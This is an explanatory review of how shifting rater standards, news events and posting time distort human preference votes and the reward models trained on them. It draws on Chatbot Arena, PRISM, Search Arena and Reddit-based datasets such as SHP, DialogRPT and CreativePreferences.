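Comparisons were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then stayed 4 to 6 points below it from December. Arena had few votes and few models in those early months, and 92% of the votes in the study come from 2024. The flat trend is also an average, so some of the stronger models could have gained while others lost.

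### Comparing each pair and each voter with itself

The share of rejections can rise simply because people see different models. Suppose voters reject both answers 10% of the time for one pair of models and 30% of the time for another. If the weaker pair's share of the votes grows from half to three-quarters, the overall rejection rate rises from 20% to 25%, though nobody has become stricter. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with pair fixed effects, which give every pair its own constant:

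probability of "both are bad" = pair constant + β × months since May 2023

The constant accounts for how good the two models are, so the monthly rise, β, depends only on how votes on the same pair change over time.

Few pairs stayed on the site for long. The median vote went to a pair that people judged for only about two months, so the 15-month trend combines many short, overlapping trends. Among pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was smaller, 1.10 points a month.

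A change in who votes could also make ratings fall, as probably happened with prizewinning books. Chen and colleagues therefore added a constant for each voter. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared votes by the same voter on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, but this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and is much less precise. Arena identifies voters by their network address, so some of these voters are probably several people sharing a connection.

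Later arrivals were stricter too. The share of people's first recorded votes that were "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each month of arrival. These people had no record of using Arena before, so they may have formed higher standards by using better AI elsewhere. A single encounter with a strong model doesn't seem to raise standards, because voters were no harsher just after seeing one.

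Chen and colleagues think voters' standards rise with the general progress of AI. The average strength of the models on Arena rose at an almost constant rate over the period, so the data can't separate the effect of this progress from that of anything else that grew steadily.

### Whether the answers became worse

An unchanged model can give worse answers if people ask harder questions, or if the company running it changes its settings or hidden instructions. A redesign of Arena's voting page could also affect votes. Chen and colleagues checked whether the rise remained after accounting for each of these.

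| Possible cause | Test | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Main estimate | 1.71 |
| Prompts | Adjust for language, code, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Prompts | Only easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Serving | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Serving | Only models with downloadable weights | 2.12 |
| Serving | Only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
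| Interface | Only changes between the 11 major page updates | 2.61 |
| Interface | Only changes between all 56 page updates | 1.03 |

The rise persists in every test, though its size varies a good deal. It also appears in each of the seven most common languages.

The tests for prompts are the weakest, because the log doesn't contain the text of any question or answer. Chen and colleagues had to rely on labels such as language, length and difficulty. They calculated that unrecorded differences could explain the whole rise only if they were 36 times as strong a source of bias as the recorded ones. This assumes that prompts could explain at most 2.6% of the variation in votes. If prompts could explain 10%, the unrecorded differences would need to be only 2.7 times as strong.

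### Correcting drift with unchanged models

If voters become stricter about all models at once, a site can measure the drift with models that never change and subtract it. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes using only pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that from the change on the model's own pairs. For example, if the share rises by 6 points from January to May on one model's pairs and by 5 points on other models' pairs, the corrected rise is 1 point.

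Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models had a significant rise, and the average was 1.40 points a month. A site that tracked each model separately could have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. The correction reduced the average to 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

The same method could remove part of the effect of a news event. If an event made voters stricter about everything for a month, the change would show up in the votes on the reference pairs. But if the event made voters favour answers that mentioned it, the share of "both are bad" votes might not change, and the correction would leave the new preference in the data. Monthly estimates would also average an effect that lasted only a few days over the whole month, making it harder to detect.

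### Signs of events in the votes

Most news stories hold the public's attention for days or weeks, so they should produce temporary bumps rather than a steady rise over 15 months. Arena's votes do show signs of something that affects many pairs in the same week.

The uncertainty of Chen and colleagues' main estimate, the monthly rise, is one sign that votes on different pairs are not independent. The standard error was 0.07 points when they allowed only for correlation among votes on the same pair, but 0.18 when they also allowed for correlation among votes cast in the same calendar week. The 95% confidence interval widened from about 1.6–1.8 points to about 1.4–2.1.

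Chen and colleagues give a news event and a temporary change to the site as examples of what might shift a whole week's votes. The larger standard error doesn't identify the cause. Some of its increase may not come from weekly shocks, because fitting a straight line to an uneven rise also leaves neighbouring votes with similar errors.

The arrival of a new top-rated model is an event with a known date, at least for people who follow AI. Chen and colleagues estimated the change in the share of "both are bad" votes at five such dates, again within pairs of unchanged models. The share rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and fell by 1.3 points when a version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024. At two other dates the changes were about 1 point and not statistically significant.

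Small jumps like these mean little. When Chen and colleagues applied the same method to 36 dates away from any major page update, the average jump was 1.6 points, up or down, and 14% of the jumps were statistically significant, though the test should flag only 5% by chance. Studies of surveys interrupted by unexpected events have a similar excess of false positives. The GPT-4o jump is large enough to stand out, but Arena had updated its voting page four days earlier, so the cause is unclear.

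The largest jump, 8.7 points, came on 7 August 2024. A new version of ChatGPT's model had just appeared on the site, and daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. The jump could have come from newcomers with different standards or from a change among regular voters. The log ends a week later, too soon to tell whether the effect faded.

Without the text of the prompts, researchers can't tell from this log whether people asked more about an event while it was in the news, or whether answers that mentioned it won more votes.

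### Changes in what people ask

The mix of questions on Arena has changed a great deal. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese peaked at 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. Maths, coding and longer conversations also became more common. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena and has complained about how the site treats them, but these figures come from language labels in Arena's data.

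The Chinese peak shows that a single event can temporarily change who comes to the site or what they ask. But that event was the site's own announcement, and Singh and colleagues didn't examine whether subjects in the news produce similar peaks.

A change in the questions people ask can alter comparisons between models as well as absolute judgments. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. B wins 76% of the comparisons if 80% of prompts are of the first kind, but only 34% if 20% are, even though the models and the voters' standards stay the same. An election could have the same effect if it brought many political questions that one model handled better.

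Some questions recur, which allows a cleaner comparison. In the conversations Singh and colleagues could see, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### Current events in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) also found that model rankings depend on the subject of the conversation. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, talked with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could talk about anything, and the reverse was true of Claude 2.

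Kirk and colleagues collected all 8,011 conversations between 22 November and 22 December 2023 and report that the timing affected the topics. People asked about Christmas celebrations and about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, which had escalated into war that October. In one group of 23 almost identical opening prompts, people asked for the model's views on the conflict.

This is good evidence that events influence what people ask, but it doesn't show how much. Participants in the study had to hold some of their conversations about controversial subjects, and some would probably have chosen this conflict in any year. There is no data from another month for comparison.

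Some participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues said they wanted a model to "be up to date with current affairs". The researchers analysed topics, model rankings and the effects of choosing different raters, but not whether up-to-date answers got higher scores. A small effect would be hard to detect, because when they grouped almost identical answers to almost identical prompts, the highest and lowest scores in a group differed by 36 points on average.

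### Whether voters prefer current answers

Questions about current facts are common on Search Arena, a part of Arena for models that can search the web. For their paper *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes there between 18 March and 8 May 2025. In samples of 100 prompts, a language model classified 61% of those from Search Arena as requests for current facts about real-world entities, events or products, compared with 25% of those from the ordinary Arena. Traffic rose when companies updated their models or the site made announcements. Miroyan and colleagues report no rise linked to outside news.

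Their evidence that voters prefer current answers is indirect. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often than others. After reading some of the losing answers, the researchers thought the likely reasons were that Wikipedia articles can be long and only loosely related to the question, and that they are poorly suited to questions about very recent events. In one example about sports news, the voter preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information.

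Miroyan and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary Arena, one with web search and one without. Neither version had a clear advantage across 544 votes, but voters preferred the version with search on requests for a specific fact (p = 0.012). Search can make an answer more precise as well as more current, so this result doesn't show that voters preferred recent information.

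Someone who asks for last night's score needs a current answer, so even a clear preference for current answers to such questions wouldn't show that voters give too much credit for topicality.

However, voters may reward the appearance of research. Answers with more citations won more often, and citations irrelevant to the claim were almost as strongly associated with winning as those that supported it. A link to that morning's news could therefore win votes without improving the answer, although Miroyan and colleagues didn't test this.

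The need for current facts could also explain the drift on Arena. A model that never changes becomes more out of date every month, so if voters ask two such models about recent events, both answers get worse over time. Voters would then choose "both are bad" more often, with no change in which model wins, which is what Chen and colleagues found. Their log doesn't label whether a question needs recent information, so their tests don't rule this out.

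But outdated knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the drift. Within the same pairs, "both are bad" votes were 17.8 percentage points more common in August 2024 than in May 2023. If a quarter of the questions needed current facts, as in the later sample, the share of "both are bad" votes on those questions would have to rise by 71 points to account for the whole increase.

### Labels made close together in time

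If people's standards vary from day to day, two people should agree more when they judge an item at about the same time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify, and the software recorded the time of every label. The study measures agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

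| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The longer time gaps may not have caused the drop in agreement. It fell from 0.92 in the first full batch of tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, and the gaps grew over the same period. In the later batches, two annotators increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests fatigue. All three annotators were students, and some of the later work coincided with tests and the end of the semester. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would help separate these explanations.

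The near-perfect agreement between labels made within a minute of each other is also a little suspicious. The annotators couldn't see each other's labels, but people who labeled the same tweet that close together may have been sitting in the same room and talking. News probably doesn't explain the pattern, since the tweets dated from 2021 and 2022 and the task was to judge their tone.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators complete each batch within a set period. This may well raise agreement, but it would also expose everyone who judges an item to the same news. If an event sways all three annotators in the same direction, they will agree, and a high kappa will not show that they would have chosen differently a month later.

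## What a pairwise comparison removes and what it leaves

When people choose between two answers, anything that raises their opinion of both equally can't affect which one wins. News often has this effect, so pairwise comparisons remove part of its influence. They leave any advantage the news gives to only one answer, which can happen when raters like answers that mention the event.

### Two effects of salience

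A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose a rater judges answer y to prompt x at time t, and puts this value on it:

u = q(y) + a·S(x, t) + b·S(x, t)·m(y)

Here q(y) is the answer's quality, and S(x, t) is the news salience of the prompt's subject, from 0 in a quiet week to 1 at the height of the coverage. The term m(y) is 1 if the answer mentions the event in the news and 0 otherwise. News adds a·S to the value of every answer on the subject and a further b·S to answers that mention the event, where the numbers a and b set the size of each effect.

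If the rater compares answers A and B to the same prompt at the same time, the gap in value is

u(A) − u(B) = q(A) − q(B) + b·S(x, t)·[m(A) − m(B)]

The a term cancels because it is the same for both answers. The b term remains unless both answers mention the event, neither does, or nobody is paying attention to the subject.

Economists use the same result when they model choices. *Static Discrete Choice Models* explains that adding the same constant to the value of every option doesn't change the probability of choosing any of them. For example, a traveller's income is the same whether she drives or takes the bus, so it can affect her choice only if it changes the appeal of one more than the other. Stata's version of a standard choice model therefore gives such a variable a separate coefficient for each option except the baseline. News salience is like income here because, on any given occasion,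 it is the same for both answers.

Greater interest in a subject mostly affects the a term. After a bank fails, a reader who has become more interested in banks will care more about both answers to a question about them. The a term can also be negative if an event makes raters harsher about everything. A changed standard affects b, and m can then be any feature the new standard favours, such as naming sources.

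The drift on Chatbot Arena followed this pattern in 2024, though news probably didn't cause it. Voters rejected both answers more often, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

### A worked example

Suppose answer A has a quality of 1.0 and mentions the event, answer B has a quality of 1.4 and doesn't, and b is 0.8. The table leaves out a because it doesn't affect the comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each gap into a share of wins.

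| | Quiet week (S = 0) | News week (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Value of B | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gap in A's favour | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share of comparisons A wins | 40% | 60% |

If half the votes come from each week, A wins 50% of them overall. A reward model that isn't given the date learns to score A and B equally. But B is better by 0.4, so the model has in effect given A a bonus of 0.4 for mentioning the event, and A keeps this bonus in every later week.

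*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result behind this step. Bradley–Terry training brings a model's predictions as close as it can to the pooled win rates in the data, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often. The fit is exact when there is only one pair of answers.

The bonus here is b times the average salience, 0.8 × 0.5. Using the average this way works well for modest effects but slightly overstates large ones. In the earlier example about bank deposits, where a quarter of the votes came from a week in which 80% of raters preferred one answer, the weekly gaps average 0.35, but the gap that fits the pooled votes is 0.30.

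A tie changes which answers a developer ends up rewarding. Suppose that in a quiet week the language model produces a third answer, which mentions the old event and has a quality of 1.1. The bonus would raise its score to 1.5, so it would beat B, although raters that week would prefer B.

The reward model can link the bonus only to something in the text, such as the name of the failed bank. It therefore learns to favour subjects that were topical when people voted, rather than whatever is topical when the model is used. If raters rewarded mentions of many different events, the model might also learn to favour wording that those mentions share, such as "this week" or a recent date.

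### Ratings and comparisons across prompts

The term a cancels only when the rater compares answers to the same prompt at the same time. Suppose a is 0.5, so that news about banks raises the value of any answer about banks by half a point. Raters who score answers one at a time would give A 2.3 in the news week and 1.0 in the quiet week, and would give B 1.9 and 1.4.

If a developer has ratings of A only from the news week and of B only from the quiet week, A appears to lead by 0.9, although it is actually worse by 0.4. The error of 1.3 is the sum of a and b. Comparing answers to different prompts can also mislead, even on the same day. In the news week, B would beat an equally good answer about kettles 62% of the time, only because B is about banks.

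Most developers compare answers to the same prompt, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) found no inherent advantage in this restriction and argued in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that comparisons across prompts could produce better reward models. Their analysis assumes that raters' biases are random and have the same distribution for every prompt and answer. A surge of interest in one subject breaks that assumption, because it pushes many raters in the same direction at once. Comparing across prompts may still be worthwhile if the labels are spread over many months, or if the subjects are rarely in the news.

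The restriction also has a drawback. As Pukdee and colleagues point out, comparisons fix a model's scores only up to a constant. If every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, a developer could add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing any prediction. The labels therefore don't determine whether an answer about banks that scores 2 is better than an answer about kettles that scores 1. This matters when a developer applies one threshold to all prompts, as Meta did when it chose replies for its chat characters to imitate.

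One advantage of ratings over comparisons is that they record how strongly people feel. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied feedback that depends on "hidden context", information that affects people's judgments but that the model doesn't receive. In one of their examples, a rater's preferences depend on the day of the week or the month, but the model ignores the date. They proved that standard training on comparisons ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. Least-squares regression on ratings instead recovers each answer's average value.

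These methods can disagree about which answer is better. Suppose everyone slightly prefers A in the news week and strongly prefers B in other weeks, and 60% of the votes come from the news week. A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Average ratings could put B first, because B's lead in the other weeks is much larger, but they would also include the a term.

The proof about comparisons assumes that people are equally likely to compare any two answers, and that the hidden context doesn't depend on which two they compare. Forum votes don't meet these conditions, because people write about an event mainly while it is in the news.

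### When comparing answers to the same prompt is enough

Showing a rater two answers to the same prompt on the same day already solves the problem for a large share of prompts. Answers about descaling a kettle or fixing a bug rarely mention the news, so m is usually 0 for both. Two answers sampled from the same language model are also likely to draw on the same knowledge of an event. If the model's training data ends before the event and the model can't search the web, neither answer can mention the event. The comparison also removes the effect of any general change in raters' mood, and of any tendency of new raters to rate everything generously.

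The objection fails when one answer mentions the event and the other doesn't. Such pairs have probably become more common as chatbots have gained web search, because a site may show an answer based on that morning's articles next to one written without them. Open-ended questions about money, health or politics allow the most such differences.

It also fails when raters are right to prefer the answer that mentions the event, as when someone asks "Is my money safe?" in the week of a bank failure. In that case b measures usefulness rather than over-reward. The same preference would be a mistake a year later, but a model without dates applies the average preference to both periods.

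Some effects don't cancel even though they apply to both answers. In the formula, news adds to the value of an answer, but it could also make raters more careless. Suppose an event attracts so many casual visitors that half of all voters choose at random. An answer that would have won 60% of the time now wins 55%, and the model learns a gap in quality of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Careless voting doesn't favour either answer, but it makes the real difference between them look smaller, so a bonus for mentioning the event counts for more by comparison.

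### Which prompts people send

The worked example used equal numbers of votes from the news week and the quiet week, but people ask about a subject most when it is in the news. PRISM's participants, for instance, asked about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians soon after it escalated into war.

Suppose people send five times as many questions about banks in the news week as in the quiet week. A then wins 57% of all comparisons. The model learns a lead of 0.26 for A, the worse answer, instead of a tie, so the bonus for mentioning the event rises from 0.4 to 0.66. If nobody asked about banks in quiet weeks, the bonus would be the full 0.8.

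Interest that cancels within each comparison can therefore still affect the results through the number of comparisons. It doesn't change the winner on a given day, but it gives the most distorted days the most weight. Collecting more votes in the same pattern would only make the model learn the wrong gap more precisely.

The effect is limited to subjects in the news. A surge in questions about banks doesn't change the win rates for answers about cooking, though it does reduce cooking's share of the training data.

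### Pairs made from Reddit votes

When reward models were new, researchers had few comparisons to train on, so several teams made their own from Reddit votes. Three of these datasets handle time differently, but all compare replies to the same post or comment. This should remove the a term as long as readers judged both replies at about the same time. But Reddit users vote on each comment separately, and an earlier comment has more time to collect votes.

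Suppose a bank fails and someone asks on Reddit whether their savings are safe. One comment appears within ten minutes. A thousand people see it and 10% upvote it, for 100 upvotes. A better comment appears five hours later, when most readers have left. Only 200 people see it, but 20% upvote it, for 40 upvotes.

Askell and colleagues took pairs of comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. This gave them 1.1 million training pairs. They removed deleted comments and comments by bots, and used only the forums they believed had the best data. In describing their method, they don't mention controlling for the age of a comment. In the example, the early comment would count as the better one.

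Their Stack Exchange pairs have the same weakness. They compared answers to the same question by score and describe no adjustment for posting date, though the answers may be years apart. In that case even the *a* term can remain, because one answer may have collected its votes while the subject was in the news and the other when it wasn't.

Most of the Reddit forums that Askell and colleagues chose cover hobbies, advice and general knowledge, but some cover sports, technology, space and uplifting news. The researchers used the votes in an early stage of training, before fine-tuning their models on smaller, more specific datasets, so the later data may have diluted any timing effects. According to Stanford's documentation for its own dataset, Anthropic, where Askell and colleagues worked, never made the Reddit data public, so outsiders can't count how often the earlier comment won.

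Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, built a set of models called DialogRPT to predict which replies people would find engaging. They measured feedback by upvotes minus downvotes, the number of direct replies, and the length of the longest conversation that followed. Their data contains about 88 million pairs of replies based on these measures, nearly half of them on votes. The two replies in each pair were posted at most an hour apart. The training pairs come from Reddit in 2011 and 2012.

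They showed in their own data that earlier replies tend to get more feedback. They therefore compared only replies to the same comment or post written within an hour of each other, much as Hessel and colleagues paired pictures by posting time. This rule would exclude the pair in the example, which has a five-hour gap.

An hour can still be a significant head start in a busy thread, and the rule allows pairs in which the earlier reply wins. The paper also describes a minimum gap in feedback, meant to make the labels less noisy. But according to Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, the page for the released code, the team applied this minimum (20 points for votes) when checking the models and not when training them. The replies in a training pair could therefore differ by only a vote or two, which a few minutes' extra exposure could easily produce.

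Of the three datasets, this one best matches the conditions of the derivation, because readers probably saw both replies on the same day and with the same news in mind. The a term should mostly cancel, but the b term should remain almost unchanged, so a reply that mentioned the day's big story would keep whatever advantage the story gave it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that social influence and differences in visibility may also remain within their pairs.

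The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) keeps a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score, so a head start can't explain that higher score. SHP would drop the example pair because the later comment has fewer upvotes. If that comment had collected 150 upvotes, SHP would keep the pair and label the later comment as preferred.

The documentation gives this rule correctly in its introduction but reverses it in the list of selection criteria, where the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other. The data match the introduction. One field records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and its value is never negative. In the raspberry pair described earlier, the preferred comment appeared two seconds after the other. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the list would keep exactly the pairs in which a head start might explain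 the result.

### What the rule about later comments leaves

SHP's rule deals well with early exposure. It also helps when interest in a story is fading, because the later comment has to get its higher score from readers who care less about the subject. But it does not remove a preference for comments that mention the news, and it can make such a preference look stronger than it is.

Suppose that three hours after someone posts the question about savings, the government announces that it will repay all depositors. Take 1,000 pairs in which the later comment mentions the announcement and the earlier one doesn't, and suppose the later comment has the higher score in 200 of them. SHP's rule keeps those 200 pairs and discards the other 800, so the comment that mentions the announcement wins in every remaining pair.

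This would happen even if readers didn't care about the announcement. The rule selects pairs by their outcome, so when one comment was written before the announcement and the other after it, anything that only late comments can contain will always be on the winning side. In pairs written entirely after the announcement, it can be on either side, so the pattern would be weaker across the whole dataset. Phrases such as "late to this thread, but" would get a similar boost.

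Some of these comments should win, because the announcement answers the question and readers benefit from knowing about it. But a model that learned from the pairs to favour the announcement would be relying partly on how the researchers chose the pairs.

The rule also doesn't remove herding, and Stanford's documentation warns that the labels may therefore differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. If a late comment with fresh news gets a burst of upvotes and passes earlier comments, herding may help it stay ahead.

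The choice of posts adds a version of the prompt-sampling problem. Reddit made it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts from any forum, so the researchers started with the highest-scoring posts of all time and searched for the 25 most similar to each. If an event helped a post reach the top, the search could bring in other posts about the same event. They took at most 50 comments from each post, but 50 comments can form up to 1,225 pairs, so one popular thread could still have a lot of influence.

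Other choices probably reduced the influence of news. The researchers used only text posts, which excludes posts that simply link to a news article, and chose forums where people ask questions and value helpful answers. A quarter of the pairs come from two forums on cooking and baking, and the forum that supplies the most pairs is for questions to engineers. News seems more likely to matter in r/changemyview, a forum for debating opinions that supplies 11% of the pairs, or in the forums for medical and legal questions. The effect on SHP may be small overall but much larger on subjects where events change what people want to read.

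### Later datasets

Researchers have since extended this approach beyond the original forums. *SHP-2* has 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas and adds posts from Stack Exchange. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the rule about later comments to 187 Reddit forums in *ComPO* and obtained 1.37 million training pairs. About 242,000 of these come from 63 forums on politics, including one for British politics and one for supporters of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign. Events probably affect these votes much more than votes on baking. The team gave its models the name of each forum but not the date, so a model can learn that two communities have different tastes but not that one community's tastes change during an election.

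*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to short stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. It also balanced the data so that the preferred story was the longer one about half the time. Posting order can't be balanced this way under the rule, because the preferred story is always the later one. The rule also shaped the test set, so when a model trained without it stalled at about 65% accuracy, part of the shortfall may have come from a mismatch between the training and test data rather than from worse labels.

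In *ValueScope*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) handled time without restricting the pairs. They trained a model to predict a comment's score from its text, the time it was posted and the title of the post. They then compared the model's predictions for a comment and for a rewritten version, such as a more polite one, while keeping the title and time the same. This removes any effect of timing that is the same for both versions, but an effect that depends on the wording would remain, just as the b term does.

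Reddit votes have become less available. Many of these projects relied on Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that no longer offers public access. Kumar and colleagues used a collection from April 2023, which they describe as the last licensed public one. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used January 2023 data from 680 forums. Models trained on these collections can't have learned bonuses for later events, though they may still have bonuses for earlier ones, such as the pandemic.

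Researchers still use votes where quality is hard to define. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) scores stories with a model asked to predict which of two would get more upvotes on Reddit. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues present the largest recent collection, which combines 317 million judgments from fields such as journalism, law and humour. They check for misleading signals such as the time of day a post was made.

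Developers now rely more on comparisons collected specifically to train general-purpose reward models. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, released in October 2024, has about 10,000 comparisons in which people recorded how much better the preferred answer was and explained their choice. An earlier dataset has ratings of the same answers on a five-point scale, so researchers can compare the two kinds of judgment directly. The written explanations could also show whether a rater preferred an answer because it was up to date.

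*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on judgments by language models. A language model without web access doesn't receive the day's news, so its judgments won't shift from week to week as a human rater's might. But it was trained on text and feedback that people produced at particular times, and any preference it picked up from them could affect every pair it labels.

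## What reward models have learned from time-stamped votes

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of news salience on a reward model, although a recent one could easily have been missed. Such a study would need a model trained on dated votes, a measure of how much attention each subject was getting when people voted, and a check on whether the model still gives the subject higher scores after attention has faded. Several studies train models on dated judgments, but none of them measures attention.

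The largest collection of these judgments is CreativePreferences, which Spangher and colleagues presented in October 2026. Its 317 million found judgments cover 2.8 million texts from seven fields, and include upvotes, editors' choices and moderators' decisions to remove a post. Most of them, 219 million, are reactions to news outlets' tweets, which limits the collection's variety. Only 16 million of the 317 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest come from totals, such as the number of likes.

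The team turned this data into 42 prediction tasks. In one, a model reads a story from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for stories written in response to prompts, and predicts whether it scored at least 10 points. For each task, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to predict the label from the text. This is close to training a reward model, but each label describes one text rather than a pair. News that raises the value of every text on a subject cancels out when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't cancel out in these tasks unless the team matched the texts by date.

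The accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.79 on the story task means the model scores a popular story above an unpopular one 79% of the time.

### Separating quality from circumstance

A model could predict votes well by picking up signals that have nothing to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the label but reflects how people posted, saw or collected a text rather than how good the text is. They look for these features in three ways:

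- Channel tests check what a feature really responds to. For example, the team scrambles the words of each story. A feature that supposedly measures plot should then stop predicting votes. If it still works, it is probably responding to length or vocabulary.
- Path tests hold a suspect variable constant. If a feature predicts votes across all years but not among texts from the same year, it was standing in for the year.
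- A language model then judges whether the feature measures the quality of the work or its circumstances, and a second model settles disagreements.

To check that the tests could detect an effect of time, the team redrew a sample of jokes so that more of the popular ones came from later years. A joke's era then predicted its popularity with an AUC of 0.75, up from 0.59 in the original sample. Among jokes from the same era, the AUC was only 0.53, so the tests correctly identified era as spurious. A news story that lasts a week would be harder to detect, because its effect could disappear within a broad era.

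The team also describes a test that would suit news better, but they haven't yet run it. It would measure how a feature relates to votes in one era and check whether the relationship holds in another. A preference for stories about a particular event should fail that test.

They correct for a spurious feature in one of three ways. If more than 60% of the texts have the feature, they stratify, fitting and testing models within groups of similar texts, such as stories of about the same length. If the feature is a piece of text they can easily remove, such as a bot notice or a web address, they delete it. Otherwise they residualize, which means predicting the model's score from the spurious features alone and subtracting that prediction.

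Suppose the model gives one story a score of 0.70 and another 0.65, while their posting times and layout alone predict scores of 0.60 and 0.40. Residualizing subtracts the predicted scores, which leaves the first story with 0.10 and the second with 0.25, so the second now ranks higher.

On the story task, residualizing on 70 spurious features lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.74, where it levelled off. Shuffling the features among stories still produced about 15% of that drop, so that part was estimation noise. The drop was larger for jokes, from 0.75 to 0.64 with 58 features. Models trained on votes clearly learn from incidental signals, though the story model kept most of its accuracy after the correction.

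The list includes many features besides timing, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The strongest of these other features on the story task concern layout, such as short paragraphs and blank lines. In a separate test, timing information alone, including the hour, weekday, year and the story's place in the thread, predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.83, better than the model that read the stories. The story's place in the thread probably matters a great deal, but that is an effect of exposure.

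Residualizing on posting time also does not remove the most important news effect. Suppose stories about storms do unusually well in the week of a hurricane. Posting time can help predict that all stories from that week will score higher, but not that storm stories will beat the others. The story task therefore provides good evidence that timing affects votes, but very little evidence about whether the model learned to favour topical subjects.

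### When news words revealed the date

A mistake in building another part of CreativePreferences gives more direct evidence that news can affect such a model. In that part, a model predicts whether moderators removed a post from one of nine Reddit forums. The removed posts came from an existing collection covering 11 months. Spangher and colleagues gathered the posts that moderators had kept, but their first batch covered at most six days per forum.

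When the team trained a simple classifier on short sequences of letters, the names of news events from those few days were among its strongest features. A post that mentioned one of these events was more likely to be in the kept set only because of when the team had collected it. After the team rebuilt the kept set by sampling evenly from all 11 months, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.76 on the five humour forums and from 0.83 to 0.81 on the four forums for longer writing. The language model's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.03.

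This confound shows that a model can learn to associate mentions of news events with approval even if nobody preferred those posts. The association came from how the team sampled the posts, so it isn't evidence of whether crowds reward topical posts. A developer could make the same mistake by collecting good examples in one month and bad examples in another, but not by asking raters to compare two answers on the spot.

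The news cycle also inflated results on a task in which a model predicts which headlines editors placed highest on newspaper front pages. One model reached an AUC of 0.86 when headlines from the same front page could appear in both the training and test data. A separate estimate without this overlap was about 0.75. The team attributes the difference to the model learning the news cycle from its training data. A developer who tests a reward model on votes from the same weeks as its training data could overestimate its accuracy for the same reason.

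### Training on the past and testing on later years

If a model has learned to favour subjects that were briefly in the news, it should become less accurate as those subjects fade. Spangher and colleagues tested for this by retraining their models on earlier years only. They compared each retrained model with the usual one, trained on all years, using later texts that neither had seen.

| Task | Last year of training data for the retrained model | Later texts | AUC, trained on all years | AUC, trained on earlier years | Loss |
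|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that at least three news outlets covered | 2021 | 203 | 0.734 | 0.668 | 0.066 |
| Joke upvotes | 2018 | 781 | 0.783 | 0.741 | 0.042 |
| Papers accepted by ICLR, an AI conference | 2024 | 413 | 0.796 | 0.785 | 0.011 |
| Conference papers chosen for special attention | 2024 | 397 | 0.595 | 0.587 | 0.009 |
| Headlines on the BBC's most-read list | 2022 | 1,535 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.007 |

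Only the losses for press releases and jokes are clearly different from zero, and the estimate for press releases is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.106. The team didn't retrain the full model for story upvotes.

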